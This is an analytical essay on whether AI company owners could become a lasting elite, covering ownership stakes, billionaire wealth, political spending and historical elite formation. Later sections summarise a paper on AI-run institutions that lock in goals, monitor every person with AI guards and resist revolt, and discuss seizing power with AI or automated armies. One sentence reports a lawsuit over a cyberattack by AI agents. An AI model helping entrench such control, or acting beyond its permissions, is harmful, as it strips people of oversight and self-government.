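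The landlords' grandchildren recovered an advantage, but an income 16% above average doesn't make someone part of an elite, and most of them had far less local dominance than their grandparents. Hungary's old elite also kept an advantage under communism. *Social Mobility and Political Regimes*, which covers 1949 to 2017, estimates that one group of high-status surnames had a persistence rate of 0.80 among inventors and 0.71 among people in Who's Who.

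### How fortunes wear down

A fortune can fade without a disaster or a foolish heir. Suppose a family earns 5% a year on its wealth after inflation and spends 4% of its wealth each year, the number of heirs doubles every 30 years, and the average person's wealth grows by 2% a year. The fortune grows by about a third per generation, but each heir's share falls by about a third while other people get richer. The table shows how much of the family's original lead each heir keeps, measured as wealth relative to the average.

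| | After one generation | After three |
|---|---|---|
| The family spends 4% a year | 37% | 5% |
| The same, with a 40% tax at each inheritance | 22% | 1% |
| A trust limits spending to 2% and avoids the tax | 67% | 30% |

Three generations on, the descendants of someone with 100 times the average wealth would have about the average in the second case, but still 30 times the average in the third.

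Investment mistakes speed up the decline, and the most common is probably staying invested in the family firm out of loyalty. An heir who keeps everything in the company that made the founder rich is betting that it will continue to do exceptionally well. Hendrik Bessembinder found in 2018 that more than half of American shares since 1926 had returned less over their lifetimes than short-term government debt.

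Lists of the rich can exaggerate how many families lose their wealth. Of the 400 people on *Forbes*'s first list of the richest Americans in 1982, only 34 were still there in 2014, according to Robert Arnott, William Bernstein and Lillian Wu. Some had died and their money had been divided. But the minimum fortune to get on the list also rose from $75 million to $1.55 billion, so many people must have dropped off while getting richer. Someone who had only just qualified in 1982 needed their fortune to grow by almost 10% a year, after tax and spending, to stay on the list.

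Marriage wears down advantages that money can't buy. In Clark's model, if *m* is the correlation between spouses in whatever they pass on to their children, then

*b* = (1 + *m*) / 2

*b* would be 0.5 if people married at random and 1 if spouses always matched exactly, in which case the advantage would never fade. Clark's estimate of 0.79 implies that *m* is about 0.57. He interprets *m* as genetic, but the arithmetic is the same for skills or connections. An elite that marries only its own members can therefore last much longer, as the slaveholders' families and the leading clans of Venice suggest.

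Professionally managed trusts already weaken several of these forces:

- **Spending.** Trustees can limit what heirs receive, and creditors usually can't seize the principal.
- **Poor investment.** Managers can spread the money across many assets, although an annual fee of 1% takes about a quarter of a fortune over 30 years.
- **Taxes.** Several American states allow trusts to last for ever. South Dakota has done so since 1983. In 2026 an American can put $15 million into such a trust free of federal estate and gift tax, and the growth can then escape estate tax in every later generation.
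- **Division.** A trust keeps the capital in one place, but a growing number of relatives still have to share the income.
- **Marriage.** A trust can usually protect the money from a divorce, but it can't make the heirs as able or as well connected as the founder.

An heir's ability matters less when somebody else manages the money, so trusts may do more to preserve a family's fortune than its influence. Trusts do not protect a fortune from a government that decides to confiscate it. They also cannot stop new fortunes from growing faster, which is how Britain's landowners lost their lead.

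### Two ways to date the end of an elite

How long an elite lasts depends on what counts as losing its position. Within three or four generations, most of the original families have often lost their place among the very rich, as the Vanderbilts did. A small advantage can last much longer. People who share surnames with Florence's elite of 1427 still have 5% more income than others almost 600 years later, though that gives them no control over the city.

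The shorter period better measures how long an elite dominates a society, while the longer one shows how long its descendants benefit. A permanent elite would have to avoid both kinds of decline. None of these studies found a group of families that kept its whole lead, although some groups lost it so slowly that people at the time might not have noticed.

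## The owners of AI companies at the end of 2026

Most AI fortunes are less than five years old, so nobody can yet measure how well families will keep them. AI has already enriched its owners, though most of the gains have gone to people and companies that were already rich. The owners have also started spending heavily on politics, with mixed results, and they have not managed to keep newcomers out.

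### Who owns the companies

Anthropic's ownership is the best documented, because the company went public in November 2026. The figures in the table are at the offer price of $83 a share and come from Lichtenberg's *Amazon and Google will own nearly 30% of Anthropic after today’s IPO* (2026) and 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic IPO* (2026).

| Owner | Share of the company | Value | Votes |
|---|---|---|---|
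| Amazon | 14.6% | $161 billion | None |
| Google | 13.4% | $147 billion | None |
| The seven founders | 12.6% | $139 billion | 50.1% |
| Everyone else, including staff, investment funds and the public | about 59% | about $655 billion | 49.9% |

These stakes add up to about $1.1 trillion. *Fortune* also reported a valuation of $1.5 trillion, which probably includes shares that staff and lenders have a right to receive later.

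The founders' majority comes from a single special share, so their power doesn't depend on how much of the company they own. All seven have pledged to give away 80% of their stock (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Here's who's getting the richest from Anthropic's $81 billion IPO*), but the pledge isn't legally binding. A founder who honoured it would still have about $4 billion.

Amazon and Google have gained more than Anthropic's founders. Together they have put roughly $51 billion into Anthropic and made a paper profit of about $260 billion. Some of that profit belongs indirectly to people who were rich long before Anthropic existed. Jeff Bezos owned about 8% of Amazon at the end of 2025. On that basis, his indirect stake in Anthropic is worth about $13 billion, nearly two-thirds as much as a founder's stake.

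More than 400 venture investors also own part of Anthropic, and no venture firm has more than 5%. Iconiq, one of the biggest winners, has invested over $6 billion since 2025 and has a stake worth more than $26 billion. Jennifer Harris wrote in the New York Times in April 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had raised over $150 billion between them, mostly from venture capitalists, private equity firms and foreign governments' investment funds (quoted in New Savanna, *How long can democracy withstand the assault of AI?*, 2026).

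OpenAI's largest owners are Microsoft, with 27%, and the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation, with 26% (Pritchard, *Who Owns ChatGPT?*, 2026), though later fundraising may have reduced both stakes. Only the foundation appoints the board. Its equity and share rights in OpenAI were worth about $167 billion at the end of 2025 (EconoTimes, *OpenAI Foundation Held About $167 Billion in OpenAI Equity and Share Rights*, 2026). A large part of the AI boom's gains therefore belongs to an organisation that has no heirs, although its directors decide how to use the money.

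Ordinary savers own a larger share of the chip companies. Nvidia has been publicly traded since 1999. Its co-founder Jensen Huang owns less than 4% of it, and investment funds, including many that manage pensions, own most of the rest. But by Trammell and Patel's figures, the richest 1% of American households own 54% of public shares and the poorer half own 1%. Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026) reports that American households' portfolios gained $10.3 trillion in 2025. If the gains followed ownership, the average household made about $4 million in the richest 1% and about $1,500 in the poorer half.

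### How much richer the top has become

The world has 3,302 billionaires with $19.7 trillion between them, according to the Swiss bank UBS (2026), which counts them every year. They had $15.8 trillion in 2025 and, in the bank's earlier reports, about $12 trillion in 2023. The rise is clearer than the exact total, because other counts published in 2026 differ a lot. *There are fewer than 4,000 billionaires worldwide* (Gioino, 2026) gives $15.1 trillion, and *A riqueza dos bilionários do mundo está crescendo mais rápido do que* (Cohen, 2026) gives $20.1 trillion.

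The richest 1% of US households held 31.9% of the country's household wealth at the end of 2025. Kiowa County Press' *Surging stock market, Trump policies boost wealth for top 1%* notes that this is the highest share since the Federal Reserve's figures began in 1989. Bloomberg Government's *Rich Americans Had a Good 2025, While Everyone Else Fell Behind* (2026) attributes the recent rise mainly to three years of stock market gains.

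It is hard to say how much of this is due to AI. UBS identifies 440 "moonshot" billionaires, who back very ambitious ventures and have $5.6 trillion, and it assigns nearly 40% of that money to AI. That would be about $2.2 trillion, or 11% of all billionaire wealth. But UBS seems to sort these people by what they invest in, which may not be how they got rich. Some fortunes also can't be divided cleanly between AI and other businesses. ABC News' *The number of billionaires surges past 3,000* (2026) says SpaceX's share offering briefly took Elon Musk's wealth above $1 trillion. SpaceX makes rockets, but it had also bought Musk's AI company, xAI.

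The share that went to people who were already billionaires is easier to estimate. The number of billionaires rose by 383 in the past year, and their total wealth rose by $3.9 trillion. If the additional billionaires had $3 billion each on average, they would account for about $1.1 trillion, leaving around 70% of the increase for those who were already on the list. Gioino reports that 29 people hold over a quarter of all billionaire wealth, up from 7% in 2017. Anthropic's seven founders hold less than 1% of it.

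### Zucman's 19 households

The economist Gabriel Zucman told Harris that 19 American households had added $1.8 trillion to their wealth in two years, and her essay made the figure famous.

The $1.8 trillion gain almost certainly covers both 2024 and 2025. The 19 households, the richest 0.00001% in the country, gained about $1 trillion in 2024, which raised their share of American household wealth from 1.2% to 1.8%, according to InvestmentNews' *Just 19 US households controlled 1.8% of total household wealth in 2024*. The campaign group Patriotic Millionaires put their further gain at $670 billion by 28 October 2025, which brings the total to $1.67 trillion with two months of the year left. Over the two years, the households' combined fortune would have more than doubled, from about $1.6 trillion to $3.4 trillion.

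Common Dreams names Musk, Bezos, Mark Zuckerberg, Bill Gates and Warren Buffett among the 19. All five were billionaires long before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, and Buffett made most of his money from insurance, railways and consumer brands. The figure also covers whoever is in the top 19 at the time, not a fixed set of families. It is good evidence that the gap between the richest Americans and everyone else is growing, but it doesn't show that AI has put new people at the top.

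Zucman argues more broadly in *J’ai une bonne nouvelle à vous annoncer* (2026) that the very rich use their money to buy media companies and fund campaigns, then use the resulting power to protect their money. In 1987 the richest 0.0001% of the world's households had wealth equal to 3% of a year's world output, and now they have 17%. Simon (2026), in *Comment Zucman fabrique une oligarchie avec deux chiffres*, dismisses the idea that billionaires threaten democracy. The 17% compares a stock of wealth with one year's production, so it is not the share of the world's wealth or output that these households own. But their share of the world's wealth has risen, because total wealth has not grown as much relative to output since 1987. Whether that threatens democracy depends on how much political power their money can buy.

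### Fortunes on paper

These fortunes consist mostly of shares, and share prices have fallen. The PHLX index of chip stocks fell by a quarter over October and November 2026, and in early December the Nasdaq Composite was about 12% below its October record. On Anthropic's second day of trading, its shares fell from about $97 to $85, reducing the value of each founder's stake by nearly $3 billion.

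The fall has not wiped out the earlier gains. Someone whose chip shares doubled and then lost a quarter of their value is still 50% ahead. But the new fortunes depend on profits that investors expect, many of which don't exist yet. In the third quarter of 2026, Anthropic had revenue of $17.0 billion and an operating loss of $567 million (Rijo 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). Its $1.1 trillion valuation was about 16 times a year's revenue at that rate. If AI turns out to be less profitable than investors expect, part of the new elite could lose its fortune.

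### Wages and the labour share

The permanent elite that Trammell and Patel describe requires income to move from workers to owners. This has happened in the United States, but mostly before the AI boom. The Bureau of Labor Statistics put labour's share of business income at 53.8% in the third quarter of 2025, the lowest since its records began in 1947. The share was above 60% in 2000, and most of the drop came by the early 2010s. Average hourly earnings still rose by about 1% after inflation during 2025.

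Harris gives more worrying figures for particular jobs. A quarter of American computer programming jobs disappeared in 2023 and 2024, though official statistics count programmers separately from software developers, a much larger group that hardly shrank. She also cites a Stanford study by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, which found that employment among young workers in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as customer service, fell by 13% relative to less exposed workers. The study found little change in pay, so young people may be losing the chance to enter these jobs before anyone's wages fall.

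Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard found even less in Denmark, where they linked surveys of 25,000 workers to payroll records and ruled out average effects of chatbots on earnings or hours larger than about 1%. But their data end in 2024, before AI agents could do a day's work on their own, so it would be a mistake to rely on this result for long.

So far, owners' wealth has risen much faster than their share of income. Stock markets let people get rich from automation years before it replaces most workers. If income does shift from workers to owners, it could also weaken the government's ability to respond. Harris cites an estimate that tax revenue falls by 10 to 15 cents for every dollar that shifts, because governments tax investment income more lightly than wages.

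### What political money has bought

In the 2026 midterm elections, AI-industry super PACs, which can spend without limit but can't give money directly to candidates, spent $79 million on 68 congressional seats. Stan (2026), in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, explains that the money came from two opposing networks:

- Leading the Future wants light regulation and a national law that overrides state ones. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is another of its main donors.
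- Public First, which has significant backing from Anthropic, wants stronger safeguards.

They fought hardest over Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law who was running in a Democratic primary for Congress. Leading the Future spent over $8.1 million against him, and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Bores lost, but his opponent had also campaigned on AI safety. In November, super PACs linked to Leading the Future spent $4.8 million on a Republican Senate candidate in South Carolina. Her opponent called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had said in October that AI money in politics clearly wasn't working.

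He may have been too pessimistic. Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) describes the groups changing tactics after a backlash in both parties. By late October, only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general-election races, according to Sledge's count as reported in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026). Spending on a candidate who is going to win anyway can't change the result, but the winner may be grateful. Any influence gained this way would show up in later votes in Congress, if it showed up at all. Leading the Future also moved more than $30 million through newly created companies in Delaware, which a watchdog says broke disclosure rules.

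*What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan 2026) describes the industry's main aim as blocking state AI rules and punishing the lawmakers who push them. The industry has had more success with the president than with Congress. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ban on state AI rules from a budget bill, but that December President Trump ordered officials to challenge such rules in court.

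Anthropic drafted a federal bill of its own, and Politico published the confidential text in October 2026. Safety advocates objected that it was weaker than the main bill before Congress, because the government could block a model only by showing a court that catastrophe was imminent. The draft would also have overridden some state laws, and Anthropic promised to rewrite that part, The Next Web reported. A month later the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed stricter rules, and David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called them "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the companies they are supposed to restrain. Both complaints could be right, since a law can be too weak to prevent a disaster and still be harder for small companies to comply with than for large ones.

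AI's owners are still a long way from turning their wealth into lasting power, and some parts of government are acting against the industry. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October, accusing it of falsely presenting ChatGPT as safe. California sued the company in November over a cyberattack by its AI agents. Voters also rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures.

### California's wealth tax

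Billionaires had much more success opposing a tax on their own wealth. Under Proposition 40, every Californian with more than $1 billion would have paid the state 5% of that fortune, once. The healthcare union behind it expected it to raise $100 billion. Billionaires spent $378 million against it, and it lost by 52.8% to 47.2%, according to Hwang (2026), *Billionaires spent $378 million to kill California’s wealth tax*. The donors included Google's co-founder Sergey Brin and its former chief executive Eric Schmidt.

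That is almost five times what the AI super PACs spent on all of Congress. It is a clear case of what Jeffrey Winters calls wealth defence.

Campaign spending was probably not the only reason the tax failed. Governor Gavin Newsom, the state's largest teachers' union and other allies of the Democratic Party opposed it, arguing that a one-time tax wouldn't fix the state's finances. Opponents also warned that billionaires would leave and take their income tax payments with them. Still, opponents outspent supporters ten to one and won by less than six points, so their spending could easily have changed the result.

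Voters also narrowly approved Proposition 42, which bans future state taxes on people's financial assets. State legislators can't override it, so removing it would take another statewide vote. ABC News' *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* (2026) reports that voters in three states supported taxes on high incomes in the same election. Californians extended a tax on incomes above $371,000, Washington voters kept a 9.9% tax on household income over $1 million, and Colorado voters approved a higher rate for top earners.

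These income taxes barely apply to the fortunes AI has created. An Anthropic founder whose shares rise by $5 billion has no taxable income from them until selling them. The union plans to try again in 2028, but it may have to overturn Proposition 42 first.

### Can newcomers still get in?

Proposition 42 protects new fortunes as well as old ones, so it doesn't keep newcomers out. The cost of computing power is a more plausible barrier. Rijo reports that Anthropic has promised to spend $895.4 billion on it over the coming years, about 13 years of revenue at the latest rate. Anthropic must pay Google and Amazon at least $231 billion of this even if it doesn't use the computing power.

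However, a high price of entry isn't a barrier in George Stigler's sense if everyone has to pay it, and Anthropic itself is a newcomer. It began in 2021 and was worth more than Walmart five years later. It also needed less money from investors than it raised, because customers have paid for much of its growth. Of the $141 billion it has raised, $131 billion is still in the bank, according to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

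More seriously, newcomers depend on the companies they are trying to beat. Amazon and Google rent chips to Anthropic, own 28% of it and sell rival models. According to Lichtenberg, about 44% of Anthropic's sales between January and September 2026 came through cloud marketplaces, where the cloud company takes a fee, up from 11% in 2023. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the cloud companies can see its prices and may put their own needs for computing power first. Lina Khan, who opened a government inquiry into these partnerships, told a reporter that they create "the deep kind of conflicts" that regulators had feared. The old elite seems to be merging with the new one more than shutting it out. Newcomers can rise very fast, but they have to give the established companies a large share of what they gain.

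Private share markets have kept small investors out, as Trammell and Patel feared, though this is changing. SpaceX and Anthropic both listed in 2026, and Scripps News' *OpenAI files paperwork opening the door to becoming a publicly traded company* (2026) reports that OpenAI took the first step towards listing in June. But venture investors had bought into Anthropic in March 2025 at a valuation of $61.5 billion, about an eighteenth of its value when it listed. New investment accounts for some of that rise, but most of the rise went to people who could buy before November 2026.

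Competition among the leading models is intense, and no company can rely on its latest model for long. A Google model took first place in the ranking by Artificial Analysis, an independent tester, on 28 October 2026, and an Anthropic model was ahead by 17 November. But Anthropic, OpenAI and Google held the top three places, so the company in first place changes much more often than the group of leading companies does.

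Cheap models that anyone can download do more to keep the market competitive. The best are Chinese and some months behind the leading models, and American companies such as Airbnb and DoorDash use them. In November the Republican chairs of two House committees called this use a security risk and recommended barring such models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure. The risk may well be real, but a ban would remove some of the strongest price competition that American AI companies face.

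All this could change if AI begins to improve itself quickly. In Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's filing, such self-improvement is the core of the company's business plan, and Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. The first developer to achieve it might gain such a large lead that nobody else could raise enough money to catch up. That would shut out competitors without any law excluding them, probably before regulators could respond.

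### Too early for persistence

Anthropic's founders are in their thirties and forties. If a generation is about thirty years, their children might take over the money around 2060 and their grandchildren around 2090. Until then, any estimate of how much of their advantage will last has to be based on older fortunes.

Older fortunes are passing to heirs in growing numbers. UBS counts 1,001 billionaires with multi-generational fortunes, up 16% from 860 a year earlier, while the number of self-made billionaires grew by 12%. The heirs of people who got rich from shops, property and software may own more of the AI economy in 2060 than the children of AI founders do, particularly if the founders keep their promise to give away most of their shares.

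Wealth and control may also end up with different people. According to Mowshowitz, a group of trustees will run Anthropic once enough of the founders have left, and the founders' children will have no special claim to the job. At OpenAI, a foundation's board already has that power. If these arrangements survive until 2090, a committee will have chosen the people in charge of the companies' AI, and the founders' grandchildren will have inherited wealth but not control.

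## What set the pace in each case, and which steps AI could speed up

The AI fortunes of 2026 are too new to show how far their owners will get toward becoming a lasting elite, but the history of older elites suggests which stages are slow and why. The years in the table are approximate.

| New elite | Source of wealth | Enrichment | Conversion | Closure | Persistence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early farming societies, western Eurasia | Scarce land, plough animals | 4,000 or more from the start of farming | At about the same time | Unknown | Inequality lasted about 5,000; families unknown |
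| Normans in England, from 1066 | Seized land | 9–20 | 0–20 | 9 against the English; never complete | Secure inheritance after 87–149 |
| Venetian merchants, from the 960s | Overseas trade | Over 300 | 60 to the first limits on the doge, over 200 to control | 35 | Over 200 for the leading clans |
| British industrialists, from the 1780s | Factories and commerce | 100 | 50 | Never complete | Often weaker by the third generation |
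| American industrialists, from 1865 | Railways, oil, steel, finance | 35 | At the same time | Never complete | Most great fortunes shrank after 1929 |
| Russian tycoons, from 1988 | State companies | 17 | 1–2, mostly reversed within 8 | Never complete | Too early to tell |
| Chinese business owners, from 1988 | Mostly new firms and property | Over 25 | Partial | Never complete | Too early to tell |

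### Taking assets or building them

In the two fastest cases, England and Russia, the new elites took over assets that already existed. Such takeovers don't seem to have become much faster over time. The Normans needed up to 20 years and the Russian tycoons 17, despite nine centuries of technical progress.

Building new assets has become much faster, taking over 300 years in Venice, 100 in Britain and 35 in the United States. By 1900, building a dominant set of fortunes took only about twice as long as the Normans had taken to seize one. So whether an elite seized its assets or built them explains a lot about how fast medieval elites formed, but much less about how fast modern ones did.

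The growth rate of the new sector explains most of the rest. Suppose that newcomers start with 5% of top wealth, and that their total wealth grows faster than the old elite's by *g* a year. For them to own half, the ratio of new wealth to old has to rise from 1:19 to 1:1, which takes

2.94 / *g* years

Dividing 2.94 (the natural logarithm of 19) by the number of years each case took gives a growth gap of about 1% a year for Venice (300 years), 3% for Britain (100 years) and 8% for America (35 years). These figures are rough because none of the groups started at exactly 5%, but fairly small differences in growth are evidently enough to separate a slow case from a fast one.

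Luck alone can't produce a gap like this quickly. Economists usually explain very high incomes by random growth, in which some people happen to have a long run of good years. *The Dynamics of Inequality* (Gabaix, Lasry and colleagues, 2016) shows that this process is far too slow to match the rise in top American incomes over the previous forty years. The model fits much better if some people belong to a group whose incomes grow unusually fast, such as star entrepreneurs, or if people at the top gain proportionally more than others.

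If everyone's fortune typically rose or fell at random by about 20% a year, it would take about 125 years for the luckiest person in a thousand to become a thousand times richer than the typical person. Someone whose company grew 30% a year faster than other people's wealth would get there in 26 years. A new elite that forms within a generation therefore almost certainly has some systematic advantage, such as control of a new technology or connections in the treasury.

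### Rulers, old elites and opponents

Governments helped create most of the elites that formed quickly. William granted the Norman barons their land, the Russian state sold its companies cheaply, and Congress helped pay for the railways. But a ruler who hands out wealth can usually take it back, as happened to Norman barons and Russian tycoons. Venice is the only case in the table where the elite closed almost completely to newcomers, and its merchants had no ruler above them who could admit outsiders or expel members. State help seems to make an elite rich faster but make it harder for its members to keep outsiders out, unless they take over the state.

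Whether newcomers displace the old elite or merge with it matters less for speed. The Normans displaced almost all of the old elite, and Russia's new rich rose just as fast even though 45% of those in Braguinsky's sample were Soviet insiders.

Salaried managers are a more recent example of a merger. In 1941 the political theorist James Burnham predicted that they would replace capitalists by running the economy through the state. Instead they became capitalists, according to the essay *The End Of Upward Mobility* (Milanović and Gilman, 2026). About 30% of Americans in the top tenth by income are now also in the top tenth both by earnings from work and by income from capital. That is 3% of the population, compared with under 1% in Mexico, and the US share has risen steadily since the early 1980s. AI could close this route into the elite because it depends on a high salary.

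Organised resistance has seldom slowed enrichment, because it usually comes too late. In the United States, the laws that did most to stop great fortunes from growing came more than thirty years after industrialists had acquired most of those fortunes. Early farmers may be an exception, since many of their communities seem to have stopped anyone from getting rich. Resistance has had more effect on closure and persistence, though not always the intended one. In Venice, the failed revolt of 1310 gave the Great Council a reason to set up the Council of Ten.

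### Faster fortunes and fixed calendars

Higher returns would directly shorten the time it takes to get rich, because differences in how much people save or how well they invest would compound faster. Trammell and Patel think returns under full automation will probably be many times higher than 5% a year.

Ownership of AI may also be more concentrated than ownership of other capital. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) gives two reasons: training a leading model is extremely expensive, and a company can run its software on all the available hardware almost at once, which favours a few winners. The paper also predicts that AI's owners will mostly be people who already own a lot of other capital. In that case, faster enrichment would mainly make the existing elite richer, as has happened so far.

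Conversion is harder to speed up in a democracy, because elections, courts and legislatures have their own schedules. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) calls this problem asymmetric acceleration. If AI compressed a century of technical progress into ten years, people would still think and negotiate at their usual speed, as if they were living through a normal century but awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Small procedural delays would become important. The US drug regulator, for example, must give 15 days' public notice of its advisory meetings, which may be one reason its meeting on the Pfizer Covid vaccine came almost a month after the trial results.

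These delays slow the owners of AI as well as their opponents, since a company that wants a favourable law also has to wait for a vote. But while fortunes are growing quickly, delay mostly helps their owners.

The taxes that governments already have might not do much in the meantime. *Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (2026) models an economy in which AI and robots gradually shift income from workers to owners. Without intervention, the Gini coefficient for wealth is about 0.63. A wealth tax reduces it to about 0.15, even though the rich in the model avoid some of the tax and move capital abroad. An income tax that pays for a basic income hardly changes it. The size of the effect depends on the model's assumptions, and 0.63 is already well below the actual American figure of 0.75. Still, the result makes sense for fortunes held in unsold shares. Most countries would have to pass a new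 law to tax those, which would take time.

Owners could also gain influence without waiting for elections, as Russia's tycoons did by dealing with one president who needed their help. An AI company might get what it wants through an executive order or a defence contract, and a group with an automated army could ignore elections. Such an army would make the group's influence much harder to take away than influence that depends on one leader's favour, which can disappear as fast as it was gained.

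### Closing the elite

Closing an elite to newcomers mainly requires a decision and the means to enforce it, so a government that could monitor everyone might do it much faster than Venice did.

The owners could become an almost closed elite without any rule against entry, if Trammell and Patel are right. Trammell and Patel advise outsiders who want to catch up in an automated economy to take unusually large risks with their money, and warn that most who try this will go bust.

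Disagreement among an elite's members could slow closure. They often gain by bringing in allies against one another, as English kings did, and an AI company losing to its rivals might do the same. Closure in one country also doesn't stop newcomers from rising in another. A quick closure therefore requires either a coalition that includes all the main owners or one owner so far ahead that the others don't matter.

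### Institutions that don't age

So far, whether an elite lasted has depended on what each new generation did with its inheritance. AI might change this by making trusts harder for heirs to undo. If people lived much longer, estates would also be divided later.

Longer lives would not help every member of a rich family. Trammell and Patel point out that if people lived much longer but had children at about the same age as they do now, heirs could wait most of their lives for their inheritance and then be enormously rich for the last two or three decades. Parents might respond by handing over wealth much earlier.

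Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, make a much bolder argument. They think AI could make it possible to build institutions that pursue a fixed set of goals for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. They argue only that this is feasible, not that it is likely, and they make several assumptions:

- AI has made full automation possible.
- Its designers can reliably give it the goals they intend.
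- The institution starts with uncontested military and economic dominance, for example because most of the world's powers agreed to set it up.
- No alien civilisation interferes.

Such an institution would first have to preserve its goals. Written constitutions do this poorly, because their authors can't say what they would have thought about problems that arose after they died. An AI system could store an entire mind that understood the goals and could answer new questions about them. Keeping several digital copies would also protect against errors. If each copy independently has a 1% chance of developing a fault, and the institution goes by the majority, the chance of a wrong answer is about 0.03% with three copies and 0.001% with five.

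The institution would then have to keep acting on those goals. Human officials have their own interests, and their views change. AI officials could be tested in thousands of simulated crises and watched by other AIs. For important decisions, the institution could start a fresh copy of an AI, whose goals had not had time to drift, or have many copies vote.

Finally, it would have to defend itself. Because machines would do all the essential work, nobody could hurt it by refusing to cooperate, so it would only have to watch for active threats. Renting enough chips to match a human brain cost about $10 an hour in 2022, by the paper's rough estimate. At that price, assigning one AI guard to each person around the clock would have cost about $88,000 per person a year. The price of computing has historically fallen by a factor of between 6 and 300 each decade. If that continued, the annual cost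 per person would fall to between $300 and $15,000 after ten years.

Finnveden and colleagues also list reasons past governments fell: foreign invasion, the death of leaders, new technology that favoured new values, and coups or revolts. They argue that a dominant institution run by loyal AIs could avoid them all. The death of leaders may matter least. They cite an analysis by Anders Sandberg, which found that eliminating ageing would keep the average dictator in power only about four years longer. But Bryan Caplan thinks succession was by far the biggest cause of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China.

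They are most confident about storing goals and defending the institution, and less sure that AI systems would stay loyal indefinitely. That caution seems right, because today's methods of aligning AI are imperfect, and the institution would also preserve any error in its original goals.

The argument is about institutions, but it could apply to families. One of the paper's examples is a system that always does what some particular group of people would have wanted. A founder could set one up to keep the family rich and in charge, which would amount to fixing the persistence rate, *b*, at 1. But the heirs might not be able to change the instructions, which would leave power permanently with the founder and give them only a permanent income.

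The assumption of dominance matters most for anyone worried about today's AI companies, because the argument starts with one institution already controlling the world and doesn't show that any company or family will get there. No elite in the table came close. If a company or family did gain that control, its rule might not wear out as earlier elites' rule has. It could make itself secure for a few decades, then use that time to make itself secure for a few centuries, without having to plan for a million years at the outset.

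### Two conditional timelines

A rough calculation shows how much higher returns could speed up the whole process. In one version, capital earns 5% a year, and in the other it earns 30%. Everything else is the same:

- The newcomers start with 5% of top wealth and the old elite with 95%. The two groups don't merge.
- The newcomers earn the full return and save 80% of it. The old elite earns two-thirds of that return and saves 60% of it.
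- No new tax, war or crash intervenes.
- Conversion starts when the newcomers have a quarter of top wealth, and takes 20 years, or five presidential terms.
- Closure starts once conversion is complete and the newcomers have half of top wealth. It takes 25 years, about as long as Venice's laws on council membership.
- A generation is 30 years, so grandchildren take over 60 years after closure.

The newcomers' wealth then grows 2% a year faster than the old elite's in the slow case and 12% a year faster in the fast case. The slow figure is the same as Lindert's estimate of how much faster wealth grew for the average British merchant or industrialist than for the average gentleman.

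| Event | Returns of 5% | Returns of 30% |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomers have a quarter of top wealth | Year 92 | Year 15 |
| Newcomers have half of top wealth | Year 147 | Year 25 |
| Conversion complete | Year 112 | Year 35 |
| Closure complete | Year 172 | Year 60 |
| Grandchildren take over | Year 232 | Year 120 |

The newcomers get rich six times as fast in the second column, but the whole process is only about twice as fast, because politics and generational change take up most of the remaining time. They also finish getting rich before they finish gaining influence, whereas in the first column they gain influence well before they own half the wealth.

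The enrichment dates depend heavily on the gap in returns. If the old elite earned the same returns as the newcomers and only saved less, the newcomers would need 294 years to own half of top wealth at a return of 5%, and 49 years at 30%. If old families bought into the new companies early enough, as Amazon and Google have done, the newcomers might never overtake them. The 20-year estimate for conversion is close to a guess, since the historical cases range from almost no time to two centuries.

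A 30% return probably couldn't last for 60 years. The newcomers' wealth would grow at least 400,000-fold, which seems impossible with the Earth's resources alone. But the high return needs to last only about 25 years to complete enrichment. If it then fell back to 5%, the later dates in the table would stay the same.

The calculation also shows how much newcomers could gain during a political delay. Supporters of the American income tax needed 18 years to get their constitutional amendment. In that time, the newcomers' share of top wealth would rise from 5% to 7% in the slow case and to 31% in the fast one.

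All these dates could come much sooner if someone used AI to take power by force, which would be more like 1066 than 1865. Conversion and closure might then take months, and an institution of the kind Finnveden and colleagues describe could start protecting the winners' position immediately.

### Turchin's case for turnover

Peter Turchin, who uses historical data and mathematical models to study why states break down, thinks AI is more likely to bring an elite down, at least at first. In his theory, poor people's anger rarely causes a revolution on its own. It becomes dangerous when a society produces more people who expect elite positions than it has positions, and some of those who miss out form a "counter-elite" that organises everyone else, much as Pareto expected.

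Earlier machines mostly replaced workers without degrees, who had little power to fight back. AI threatens the jobs of educated people, and Turchin worries most about lawyers, since Robespierre, Lenin and Castro all trained in law. The United States had 1.5 lawyers per 1,000 people in 1970 and 4 by 2010. In 2020, about a quarter of the reported starting salaries for law graduates were around $190,000 and about half were around $60,000, with almost none in between. Many in the lower group also owed $160,000 or more in student debt. Writing soon after ChatGPT appeared, Turchin cited an estimate that AI could automate 44% of legal work, and expected "a huge destabilizing shock" within about a decade.

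According to Small Wars Journal (2025), Turchin and the sociologist Jack Goldstone found that about 75% of past societies in this predicament suffered a civil war, revolution or other political collapse. That figure covers only societies already in serious trouble, so it isn't the chance of collapse for every country with a surplus of lawyers.

Persuasion's *There Is No Surplus Elite in America* calls the theory "conceptually confused and empirically false". The concept is hard to measure because nobody counts the people who expect to join the elite. One of Turchin's readers objected that America has no large generation of angry young people and no revolutionary ideology. Turchin agreed about age, since the number of people in the most rebellious age group peaked in the late 2010s, but he doesn't think age is the main cause. He also accepts that crises can end peacefully through reform, as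 they did in the United States under the Progressives and the New Deal. Turchin (2025), in *How Do Societies End “End Times”?*, adds that most countries go through a long period of disintegration before they recover.

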